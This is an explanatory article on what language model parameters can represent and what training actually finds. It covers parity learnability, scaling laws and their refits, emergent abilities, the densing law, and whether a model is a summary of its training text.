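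This result limits the claim that experts do little for reasoning. Each expert processes only some of the tokens, so with a fixed amount of text, adding experts leaves less training for each one. Nakamura and colleagues note that more data could make larger numbers of experts worthwhile for reasoning too. If the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter held at larger scale, a trillion-parameter model would need 20 trillion tokens. Repeating text may not be a good substitute for new text, since *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data than ordinary models do.

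Overall performance depends on both total and active parameter counts. In *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026), total parameters alone predicted performance with an R² of 0.93 and active parameters alone with an R² of 0.64. A formula that combined the two reached 0.99.

Developers can also combine loops and experts in one model. Jaggi made groups of four consecutive layers share one set of experts, while each layer kept its own attention and router. In three common designs with up to 7 billion parameters, this removed up to 52% of all parameters with almost no loss of quality. When new experts were added to restore the original parameter count, the model performed better than the unshared design. In a smaller test, sharing the attention parameters as well reduced quality much more than sharing the routers as well.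 Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore perform differently because one uses its experts in more layers.

### Where facts and reasoning overlap

These experiments fit the rule that parameters store facts and reasoning depends on depth, but mainly on tasks designed to require only recall or only reasoning. Recalling facts also takes computation. In experiments by Saunshi and colleagues, running four layers six times instead of once raised accuracy on factual questions from 1.8% to 6.7% without adding parameters. A version that looped only the middle layers scored 11.0%, close to the 24-layer model's 11.2%, with half as many layers. The number of parameters limits how much a model can store, but a model with little computation may not be able to retrieve all of it.

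Reasoning can also require a lot of storage. Arithmetic modulo 23 requires little, because a table for one operation has 529 entries and takes about 2,400 bits. A table for an arbitrary operation on 10,000 symbols would have 100 million entries and take 1.3 billion bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model would need some 660 million parameters to memorize it, however many times the model looped. The results on real mathematics are consistent with this. Nakamura and colleagues found that accuracy also fell when models had too few parameters for the amount of training text. The 4-layer looped model of Saunshi and colleagues did worse than the 24-layer model on word problems, although it did better on simple reasoning.

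The computation that matters can come from width as well as depth. Jelassi and colleagues kept the number of layers constant in their shortest-path experiment, so the improvement in their ordinary models came from width. Researchers also disagree about which tests measure reasoning. *Mixture of Parrots* treats HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short text, as a reasoning test, while Nakamura and colleagues treat it as a memorisation test.

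A looped model also cannot necessarily use more loops than it had in training, although the constructions of Merrill and Sabharwal need more loops for longer inputs. Ouro began training with eight loops, but its loss became unstable, so the developers reduced the number to four. When they ran the finished models with eight loops, accuracy mostly fell. The 2.6-billion-parameter version trained for reasoning dropped from 76% to 39% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. The design of Ouyang and colleagues is more robust to extra loops. Going from four loops to eight raised the loss of their smallest model by 0.06, compared with 0.45 for an ordinary loop. One extra loop raised the average test score of their largest model from 49.5% to 50.2%.

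## Functions a network can represent but training does not find

A function that an architecture can represent is also learnable if training finds suitable parameters from examples, which depends on the training method and the data as well as the architecture. Parity is the standard example of a function that transformers can represent but struggle to learn. The task is to determine whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. The string 1101 contains three, so the answer is no. Someone reading from left to right only has to remember whether the count so far is even or odd.

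Parity is the two-object version of the swapping task. If every 1 swaps the same two objects, they end in their original order exactly when the number of ones is even. Unlike the five-object version, parity needs only a fixed number of layers for strings of any length, but training regularly fails to find a solution for long strings.

### A parity network built by hand

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) constructed a two-layer transformer that computes parity with nine numbers per token. Its first attention layer weights all positions equally, which gives the share of ones in the string. The feed-forward part uses this share to mark the position that matches the number of ones, such as the third position if there are three ones. The second attention layer then uses the positional signal to check whether the marked position is odd or even.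 This network was correct on strings of up to 1,000 bits, but the transformers that Chiang and Cholak trained on parity failed to learn it.

The hand-built network is correct, but at an input length of 1,000 it gives the right answer a probability of at most about 0.5000005. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) constructs a four-layer transformer whose confidence does not shrink with length. The paper also proves that no one-layer transformer can compute parity for all lengths, so two layers are the minimum.

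### Sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function on a string is the number of its bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. Flipping any bit of a string changes its parity, so parity has the highest possible sensitivity on every string. The table compares parity with two other functions on strings of 100 bits.

| Function | Answers yes when | Sensitivity of each string | Average sensitivity | Result of training |
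|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | the number of ones is even | always 100 | 100 | failed |
| FIRST | the first bit is 1 | always 1 | 1 | learned |
| MAJORITY | more than half the bits are 1 | 0 for 84% of strings, 50 or 51 for the rest | about 8 | learned |

In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) trained networks of different sizes on 10,000 strings per function. Every network trained on FIRST or MAJORITY learned it perfectly, while those trained on parity did not reach the right sensitivities.

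The theoretical explanation starts with attention, which outputs a weighted average. With fixed parameters, attention scores are bounded, so no single position in a very long string can keep a large share of the weight. Flipping one of N bits therefore changes the average by an amount roughly proportional to 1/N.

A later step can amplify this small change. Layer normalisation, which transformers apply in every layer, subtracts the mean from a vector's entries and divides them by

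√(variance of the entries + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the entries are almost equal, the divisor is tiny and small differences become large. With ε set to zero, there is no upper limit to the amplification. To get parity right on long strings by a fixed margin, a transformer has to amplify more and more as the strings get longer.

Kövér and colleagues show that randomly chosen parameters almost never do this. Just before the normalisation, each layer of width D adds D parameters to the vector. Its entries are almost equal afterwards only if these parameters cancel nearly all the differences between the entries. The chance that they reduce the spread of the entries below a small value δ is roughly proportional to δ^(D−1), so at a width of 101, halving δ divides the chance by 2¹⁰⁰. Flipping a bit of any given long string is therefore very likely to leave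 the answer unchanged.

The chance of an exception falls so quickly with N that the chances for all lengths add up to a finite number. It follows from a standard result in probability theory, the Borel-Cantelli lemma, that exceptions almost surely stop beyond some length. A random transformer with L layers then has at least

N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings with a sensitivity of zero, for every sufficiently large N. Parity and FIRST have no such strings, so a random transformer almost surely fails to compute either of them once N is large enough.

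Each parameter setting is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. The settings that compute parity or FIRST at every length have zero volume in this space, just as a line has zero area in a plane. Such settings may exist, but a randomly chosen point has no chance of being one of them. The theorem does not apply to MAJORITY, because MAJORITY has a vast number of strings with zero sensitivity. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the settings that compute MAJORITY have positive volume.

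This preference for insensitive strings comes from the architecture. A function picked at random from all yes/no functions of long strings has only about a 63% chance of having even one string of zero sensitivity. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) had earlier found a similar difference between architectures. None of 10 million random transformers computed parity on five bits. The rate among random LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, was high enough that 10 million of them would have included well over a hundred that did.

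### What the theorem leaves open

Kövér and colleagues call functions like parity "provably unlearnable" on the basis of a proof about random parameters. Training instead follows the slope of the loss, which can lead to a region of zero volume. For example, if the loss at a point (x, y) is x², moving downhill from anywhere in the plane leads towards the line x = 0, which has zero area. Kövér and colleagues acknowledge that applying their result to trained networks relies on other research linking them to random ones.

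The theorem also applies only to sufficiently long strings, and it does not establish how long they must be. For GPT-3's width and depth, the formula gives about N⁵⁹ strings of zero sensitivity. Below about 535 bits, this exceeds the number of possible strings, so the guarantee can only begin above that length, and perhaps far above it.

The theorem applies equally to FIRST and parity, yet training at length 100 found FIRST but not parity. Zero volume therefore can't fully explain the failure on parity. Average sensitivity, which is 1 for FIRST and 100 for parity, fits the results better.

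Real transformers use a positive ε, and so did these experiments. This limits the amplification, so the effect of a single bit must eventually fall below any fixed margin as strings get longer. Kövér and colleagues prove that a transformer can then compute a function at all lengths by a fixed margin only if the function always gives the same answer on long strings. This limit may matter little in practice, because with a common ε of 0.00001, a 12-layer network can amplify differences by a factor of up to about 10³⁰.

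The result also assumes that the vectors for tokens and positions stay within fixed bounds. The four-layer network of Kozachinskiy and colleagues has no layer normalisation, but it can keep its confidence high at every input length because its position vectors include numbers that grow with the position.

### Why training struggles with parity

Partial progress on parity barely reduces the loss. Knowing 99 of 100 random bits still gives only an even chance of guessing their parity, whereas each bit of a string is some evidence about its MAJORITY. Training relies on small changes that reduce the loss a little, and for parity there may be hardly any. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) describes a different kind of network in which there is always a path to parity along which the loss decreases. From a half-learned state, however, the path can be so flat at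 first that training makes hardly any progress.

The solutions are also hard to find. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, studied small changes to the parameters of a transformer that computes parity, with outputs of 1 for yes and −1 for no. On long enough strings, even a tiny random change alters the outputs by about as much as replacing them all with 0. The parameter settings that work are therefore isolated points, surrounded by settings that compute functions much less sensitive to changes in the input.

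This result also concerns very long strings. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, and some learned parity. At length 25, the loss in the successful runs dropped suddenly, and the network became much more fragile at the same moment. Fragility increased with length for parity but hardly changed for MAJORITY.

Writing out intermediate steps removes the difficulty. If a transformer writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits and so on, each answer depends only on the previous answer and one new bit. Networks trained this way showed little fragility even at lengths of around 300. Chain of thought can therefore make a function easier to learn even when a single forward pass could represent it.

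### Networks that can fit random labels

Training misses parity even though the network can represent it. The opposite puzzle is why training finds good functions when the network can also represent so many bad ones. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made this puzzle famous in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, with an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and ships. They trained a network with 1.65 million parameters on the correct labels, then trained the same network on random labels.

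| Training labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

Random labels contain no pattern that could help with new images, so the network must have memorised the labels. The 50,000 labels, each with ten possible values, contain about 166,000 bits, or 0.1 bits per parameter, so the network had ample room. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels for n examples of d numbers each. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, this requires 103,072 parameters.

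In experiments where only some of the training labels were randomised, the network still fitted all of them. It classified the images with unchanged labels correctly and most of the others incorrectly. Training can therefore find functions that are right on thousands of images and fail on the rest. Yet when all the labels are correct, training finds a function that also works on new images. The architecture and parameter count are the same in each case, so the size of the function class cannot explain the difference. For the same reason, guarantees based on VC dimension are of no use here.

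### The appeal to simplicity

A popular explanation is that training favours simple functions among those that fit the data. Zhang and colleagues give an example from linear models. Suppose a model has two parameters and fits the data whenever they add up to 2. The pairs (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1) all fit. Gradient descent that starts from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest sum of squares, even though the training objective does not penalise large parameters.

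Several proposals hold that training a deep network favours simple functions, but they define "simple" differently. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss one by Belkin, in which training picks the smoothest function that fits the data, and one by Wilson, in which training favours functions with low Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Under either proposal, a very large network can memorise random labels, but training still finds a simple function when one fits the data.

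Experiments provide evidence of such a bias in transformers. Hahn and Rofin created random yes/no functions of ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. When the trained networks labelled all the strings, the resulting functions were less sensitive than the originals, and the effect was stronger with fewer training strings. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), this bias makes transformers very good at learning from noisy data but often prevents them from learning complex features when the data also contain a shortcut.

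Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the simplicity of a single function depends on how one describes it. A function with a short description in one language can have a long one in another, and no language is the correct one. Changing the programming language alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be large enough to reverse which of any two given functions counts as simpler. Counting parameters does not help either, since the sine curve with one parameter can fit arbitrary labels.

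Whether parity counts as a simple function depends on the measure. It is among the simplest functions of a long string by program length, since a program for it takes one line, but it is the most complex by sensitivity. The claim that training favours simple functions therefore describes the parity experiments well only if simplicity is measured by sensitivity rather than program length.

Sterkenburg and colleagues also object that nothing proves that simple functions generalise better. They know of no theorem for individual functions comparable to the classical theorems, which connect good generalisation to small classes of functions. Some newer bounds give useful guarantees for single trained networks, but only if the data have the kind of structure the bound assumes. A preference for simple functions therefore explains good generalisation only together with an assumption about the data.

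One defence of that assumption is that the world is simple, or that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. Sterkenburg and colleagues find the first claim too sweeping. A more modest defence is that particular kinds of data suit particular networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Batterman and Woodward, who attribute success on photographs to specific statistical regularities in natural images, and Teney and colleagues, who found that the usual bias suits image classification but not tabular data. The criticism is that showing a bias exists does not explain why it helps, and it does not dispute the experimental evidence for the bias.

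### Consequences for arguments from parameter count

Training selects only one of the functions that a network of a given size can represent. The fact that a trillion-parameter model could represent a planner or a simulation of physics therefore doesn't show that it probably contains one, though this is a common argument. Training can fail to find even parity, which a transformer can compute with only two layers and nine numbers per token. Only limits on what a network can represent carry over directly to the trained model. For example, no one-layer transformer can compute parity at every length, so no trained one does.

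Training a language model only to predict text does not imply that it contains only statistics about text, because the training objective scores the model's predictions without specifying how to calculate them. For example, a lookup table and the schoolbook method can make identical predictions on the sums in the training text, and so have the same loss. Which one the network learns depends on its architecture, initial parameters, training method and the rest of the data.

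## What larger models learn that smaller ones do not

Large language models predict text better than small ones trained in the same way, and the improvement follows a regular pattern. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and described the results with a formula known as a scaling law:

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L is the loss, the average of −ln p over new text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data.

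In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found errors in the published constants. They recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the points in a chart and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, enough to bias the predictions.

| Fit | L₀ | A | α | B | β | Best number of training tokens per parameter |
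|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 | about 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | about 20 |

The new fit agrees with two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used, and with the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter that they used for Chinchilla, their 70-billion-parameter model. For Chinchilla, the new constants give a size term and a data term of about 0.08 each. Ten times as many parameters would reduce the size term by a little more than half.

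### When size beats any amount of data

With unlimited data, a small model with Nₛ parameters reaches a loss of L₀ + A/Nₛ^α and can get no lower. A larger model trained on limited data can still do better. Suppose its developers have a fixed amount of computation, which is roughly proportional to N × D, and divide it between parameters and data in the best way. At the best division, a slightly larger N with a correspondingly smaller D leaves the loss unchanged, which requires

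α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The data term is then α/β times the size term, and the total loss is L₀ + (1 + α/β) × A/N^α. This is lower than the small model's limit when

N/Nₛ > (1 + α/β)^(1/α)

Even with unlimited training text, a model can match the loss of a larger, compute-optimal model only if the gap in parameter count is small enough. The largest ratio that allows a match is 10.1 with the exponents of Hoffmann and colleagues and 6.8 with those of Besiroglu and colleagues. By the newer fit, no amount of text would let a model with 10 billion parameters quite match Chinchilla, which has 70 billion and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

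This is an extrapolation, since the original experiments used at most 500 billion tokens. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) reanalysed four published sets of training results, including the one that Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed, and found other constants that fitted at least as well as those from the standard procedure. Far beyond the range of the data, estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between these fits. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the practical advice on balancing parameters and data is robust. The ratios of 7 and 10 are less secure, although the formula gives some finite ratio for any positive exponents.

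### Competition between common and rare tasks

The scaling law describes average loss, so it does not show what the larger model has learned. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, first with artificial tasks and then with language models.

Huang and colleagues also begin with the scaling law, but the exponents they quote for it, 0.46 and 0.51, match neither fit. They look more like the exponents for how fast parameters and data should grow with computation. The paper also assumes that loss falls faster with size under unlimited data than under compute-optimal training, but in the formula both losses fall as 1/N^α. Its conclusion that a large enough model beats a smaller one with unlimited data still holds, because it depends only on the ratio derived above.

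In the artificial setting, a network learns 32 regression tasks at once. Each task is to calculate some numbers from the input by a fixed linear rule, and its answers depend on features of the input that no other task uses. Some features affect the answers more than others. The network must compress the input into a limited number of values, its width, before it answers, so the tasks compete for space. Huang and colleagues prove that the lowest total loss comes from keeping the features with the highest utility:

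utility = frequency of the task × size of the feature

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and the features of each have sizes 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying each feature's size by its task's share of the data gives the first four features of the common task utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the first feature of the rare task a utility of 0.05. A network of width 4 therefore uses all its space on the common task and learns nothing about the rare one. A network of width 5 also learns the rare task's main feature.

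The small networks could represent the tasks they failed to learn. Huang and colleagues chose tasks that every network could learn individually, and the narrow network in the example could represent four features of the rare task if it dropped the common one. A network's size limits how many tasks it can perform well together, and the mixture of training data determines which ones are lost. Training for up to ten times as long did not reduce the loss further.

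A narrow network can fail to learn a rare task because common tasks keep changing its parameters. Gradients determine how each batch of examples changes the parameters, and those from a common task become weak once the network has learned that task's features. In a wide network, this happens early enough to leave spare room for the rare task. A narrow network always has more to learn about the common tasks, so their gradients overwrite whatever it learned from the last rare example.

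Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then presenting all the missed examples in one batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch but forgot it before the next, while wide networks remembered enough to build on what they had learned.

They then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which they inserted two new tasks. Both tasks used 100 random tokens from the vocabulary. In one, the tokens had a hidden order and the model had to compare two of them. In the other, the tokens stood for numbers that the model had to add in modular arithmetic, where results wrap around as on a clock. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, and the models trained on only half of them. At the lowest frequency, one example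 appeared in every ten batches of about 4 million tokens each, or about 5,000 times in the longest run.

Larger models learned rarer tasks. They also gave correct answers to examples that were not in the training data, so they had learned the hidden structure and not only the examples. On modular addition, only the larger models did this, and only at the higher task frequencies. The comparison task requires storing just one number per token, to record its position in the order. Even the 4-million-parameter model has ample room for that, so limited expressive power is unlikely to explain its failures on this task.

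The gradients showed the same interference as in the artificial setting. Huang and colleagues measured how closely the changes caused by ordinary text lined up with the direction that would improve the comparison task, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average was below 0.0001 in the model with a billion parameters and 0.10 in the model with 20 million. In the smaller model it also swung widely from batch to batch, so ordinary text kept pushing the parameters for this task back and forth. The loss on the task was higher when 100 examples arrived together every 100 batches than when one arrived in every batch.

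These results concern two small tasks, and the largest model had 4 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues do not claim to explain scaling completely, since larger models can also express more functions and learn more from each example. The results imply that teaching a task by making it more common in the training data may take fewer resources than enlarging the model. Developers can also often teach a small model a missing task through further training.

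### An experiment in which the smallest model generalised best

Barron and White (2025) report an apparently opposite result in *Too Big to Think*. They trained four transformers on every single-digit addition and subtraction except 5+7, 7+5, 5−7 and 7−5, then tested each omitted problem ten times. In a separate experiment, the models learned 50 sentences about capital cities.

| Parameters (arithmetic version) | Layers | Width | Correct answers to the withheld problems | Capitals recalled |
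|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 1 | 14 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% |
| 5,260 | 1 | 28 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 19,940 | 1 | 56 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.63 million | 6 | 384 | 0 of 40 | 100% |

Barron and White conclude that a small model has to learn rules because it lacks the capacity to memorise, and that a larger model memorises because it has that capacity. Training the largest model for 1.5 million steps instead of 30,000 did not change its result. When the models learned arithmetic and capitals together, no model solved the withheld problems.

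The experiment is too small to support a general rule. The smallest model differs from the others on only four problems, and it did not learn to add in general, since it got none right on additions with numbers up to 19, excluding those with two single-digit numbers. Barron and White tested each model every 250 steps and reported its best score, which included the withheld problems. The smallest model reached 100% at several points in training, which is weaker evidence than a stable solution would be. The largest model also had a learning rate a thousand times lower than the others, although this cannot explain why the two middle models failed.

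Lack of capacity may not be the explanation either. The answers to the 196 training problems contain at most about 830 bits, and the model's 1,460 parameters could store about 2,900 bits at the rate of 2 bits per parameter measured in larger models. But a slightly larger version of the model could not store 50 capitals, so that rate may not apply to networks this small.

Large language models also differ from the larger networks here because they train on far more text than they could store, whereas a model with 10 million parameters has far more room than 196 short problems need. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, where the new tasks competed with billions of tokens of text, the larger models were the ones that generalised.

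### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Average loss falls smoothly as models grow, but scores on some tests appear to jump. In 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it, large ones have it, and the change can't be predicted from the trend among the small ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialised programming tasks among the reported cases. If such jumps are real, experiments on small models could miss abilities that appear at ten times the size.

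Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model must write a ten-digit number and gets a point only if every digit is right. If the digits are independent, a steady improvement on single digits produces a sharp rise in the score:

| Chance that a digit is right | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
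| Chance that all ten are right | 0.1% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 59.9% | 90.4% |

As models grow, gradual improvement can look like a sudden jump on a pass-or-fail test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general mechanism as a threshold on a continuous score. The pass-or-fail test measures only how often the score exceeds the threshold. A test that counts how many digits are wrong would show gradual progress in the same models.

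This explains some of the reported jumps, but not all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, reports that researchers have also found sharp transitions in continuous measures, including the loss on individual examples and models' internal values during training. According to the review, it is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in the mechanism.

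Chance explains part of the remaining jumps in ability between model sizes. The result of a training run depends on its random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that on some tasks the runs at a given size fall into two groups, one that succeeds and one that fails. The share of successes rises gradually with size, but a researcher who trains only one model of each size sees a jump. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs 20%. If the share of successes rises from 40% to 60%, the average score rises from 48% to 62%, while the median rises from 20% to 90%.

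Zhao and colleagues also found this division between successful and failed runs in continuous measures of loss, so the scoring does not cause it. The division can appear abruptly at a certain model size, well below the size at which most runs succeed. A small model may therefore have failed by chance, and another run at the same size might have succeeded.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports similar results for Pythia, a family of open language models, and links the jumps in ability to a few attention heads learning to concentrate on particular positions in the text. When this happens during training is also partly random. Changing the output of a small set of heads could produce an ability before the model had learned it on its own.

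Michaud and colleagues proposed an explanation for how abilities can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. If a model learns very many separate skills, each abruptly but at different times, the small drops in loss add up to what looks like a smooth curve. This fits the finding of Huang and colleagues that models learn tasks in order of frequency, although their theory concerns features that a wider network adds one at a time.

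A sudden rise in a test score is therefore weak evidence that a new kind of computation becomes possible at some parameter count. Size changes how likely training is to find a solution, and training runs at the same size can succeed or fail. Larger models still solve harder problems on the whole, but *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that each additional parameter extends the range of problems a model can solve by less than the previous one did. It also finds that larger models do not consistently need shorter chains of thought.

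### The densing law

All these comparisons are between models trained in similar ways. Over time, training methods and data have also changed, and a given number of parameters now supports much higher scores than it did in 2023. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure the rate of this change. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

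A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. Its density is that number divided by its actual parameter count. If a model with 4 billion parameters performs as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3.

To estimate this number, Xiao and colleagues trained six reference models with 5 million to 828 million parameters and fitted a scaling law for their loss on written solutions to benchmark questions. These models were too small to score much better than chance, so they used larger models from the same family to fit a second curve relating loss to score. They could then convert any model's score into a loss and that loss into a parameter count, assuming that the reference model had trained on a trillion tokens.

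Sun Maosong's team applied the method to 29 open models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the densest models of 2024 reached about 3. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Tsinghua University reports in *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* that a later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score would halve every 3.5 months.

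Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the increase in density to larger and better training datasets. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. If the scaling law constants from Besiroglu and colleagues hold for that much data, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens predicts text as well as one with 23 billion parameters trained on one trillion. The smaller model would have a density of 2.9 even with no improvement in architecture or data quality.

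Sturb and LawrenceC ask in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* whether the law merely reflects developers spending more computation on small models. They also criticise the use of tiny reference models, because estimating a large model's effective size from them requires a long extrapolation, and say that the analysis does not control for some obvious confounding factors. But they accept that scores on tests such as MMLU and HumanEval have risen for models of a fixed size, often dramatically.

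Progress looks slower when researchers hold computation constant instead of parameters. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses thousands of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores attainable with a given amount of training computation. On four of six benchmarks, estimates from earlier models still held for later ones. The exceptions included mathematical reasoning, where attainable scores kept rising.

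Benchmarks can also exaggerate the gains. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some training data contain test questions or close copies of them, and that some developers optimise their models for the tests. They also found that compressing a large model usually doesn't raise its density. Of the compressed models they examined, only Gemma 2 9B was denser than the model it came from.

Models of a given size have improved over time, though the exact rate is doubtful. Two networks with the same architecture and size can represent the same functions, so when a later model does better than an earlier one, the earlier network could already have represented the better behaviour, but its training did not produce it. MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched or beat the 7-billion-parameter Mistral 7B about four months after Mistral's release. A model's scores are thus a lower bound on what a network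 of its size can do, and the early models were far below the limit. Running the same layers several times can further improve reasoning without adding parameters.

The trend cannot continue indefinitely for behaviour that depends on stored information. If the required number of parameters kept halving every 3.5 months, after five years a network with 7 million parameters would match one that now has a trillion. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the smaller network could store about 3 megabytes. That might be enough for many procedures, but not for all the information stored in a trillion-parameter model. Li found no improvement over time in the recall of obscure facts by models of a fixed size.

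## Whether a language model is a summary of its training text

The table lists five versions of the claim that a language model is a summary of its training text. They differ in what the parameters would have to contain and in how the model would respond to a text it has never seen.

| Version | What the parameters contain | Response to a new text |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | the training text itself | none, or a quotation from a similar passage |
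| Lookup table | the next token for every whole context | none, if the table lacks that context |
| N-gram statistics | how often each token follows each short sequence | a token that is common after the last few tokens |
| Lossy compression | an approximate version of what the text says | a paraphrase or a blend of existing passages |
| Inferred procedures | rules that account for patterns in the text | a correct answer wherever the right rules apply |

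An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens, where n is usually a small number such as three or five. A model can fit more than one version. For example, it might store a few famous passages word for word and still use a procedure for arithmetic.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" and describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed", using probabilities for how the forms combine but "without any reference to meaning". In Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021), Bender said more plainly that the model learns patterns from its training data and reproduces them. This view is closest to the n-gram version, but with longer sequences, since Bender and colleagues note that transformers use far more context than n-gram models do. They also deny that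 the text a model generates is based on communicative intent or on any model of the world. Measuring a model's size could not settle whether it has communicative intent, because the answer depends partly on definitions.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that a language model is a lossy compression of its training text. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) begins with a photocopier that saved memory by storing similar-looking parts of a page only once. When it copied a floor plan with rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, it labelled all three 14.13 in sharp, readable print. Chiang calls ChatGPT "a blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web", after the image format that discards detail to save space, and explains its invented facts as the same kind of error. He argues that the model fills gaps by blending what lies on either side, as when it describes losing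 a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence.

### Copies and lookup tables

A verbatim copy of the training text would not fit into the parameters. At the measured rates of 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters can hold 250 to 450 gigabytes. At roughly four bytes per token, a training set of 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's, takes up about 60 terabytes as plain text.

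Plain text is an inefficient way to store language, so a fairer measure of its information content is the number of bits that remain after the best possible prediction. In the scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues, even a model with unlimited parameters and data has a loss of 1.82, or 2.6 bits per token. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens contain about 4.9 terabytes that cannot be predicted from general knowledge of language. This is 11 to 20 times as much as the trillion parameters hold. Even if every parameter stored 16 bits, the total would be 2 terabytes.

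The figure of 4.9 terabytes is rough because it depends on the kind of text and how it is divided into tokens, and repeated passages would lower it. For smaller models, the gap between the information in the training text and what the model can hold is so wide that this uncertainty hardly matters. Qwen3 8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which contain about 12 terabytes by the same measure, and it can hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Models do store some passages word for word, especially those that occur many times in the training data, but these can only be a small part of that data.

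A complete lookup table is even less feasible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible contexts of 20 tokens, and the table would need an entry for each. Current models accept contexts of up to a million tokens.

Most of those contexts are gibberish. A table of only the contexts that occur in the training text would have at most 15 trillion entries. But one could start from almost any 20 tokens of the text and follow the table to recover what comes next, so the table would contain nearly as much information as the text and would be too large for the same reason. It would also have no entry for most new sentences.

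Size alone does not rule out the n-gram version, because tables for short sequences do fit. There are 10 billion possible two-token contexts, and storing the most likely next token for each takes about 21 gigabytes. A table for three-token contexts would need over 2,000 terabytes, but it would be far smaller if it left out sequences that are rare or never occur.

### A machine that converses by lookup

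In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes the most famous lookup table of this kind. He imagines programmers who list every conversation that a person could type in an hour and in which one side's replies are all sensible. A simple machine searches the list for conversations that begin with what the two sides have typed so far, picks one at random, and types the next sentence from it. The machine can respond sensibly to anything, yet Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

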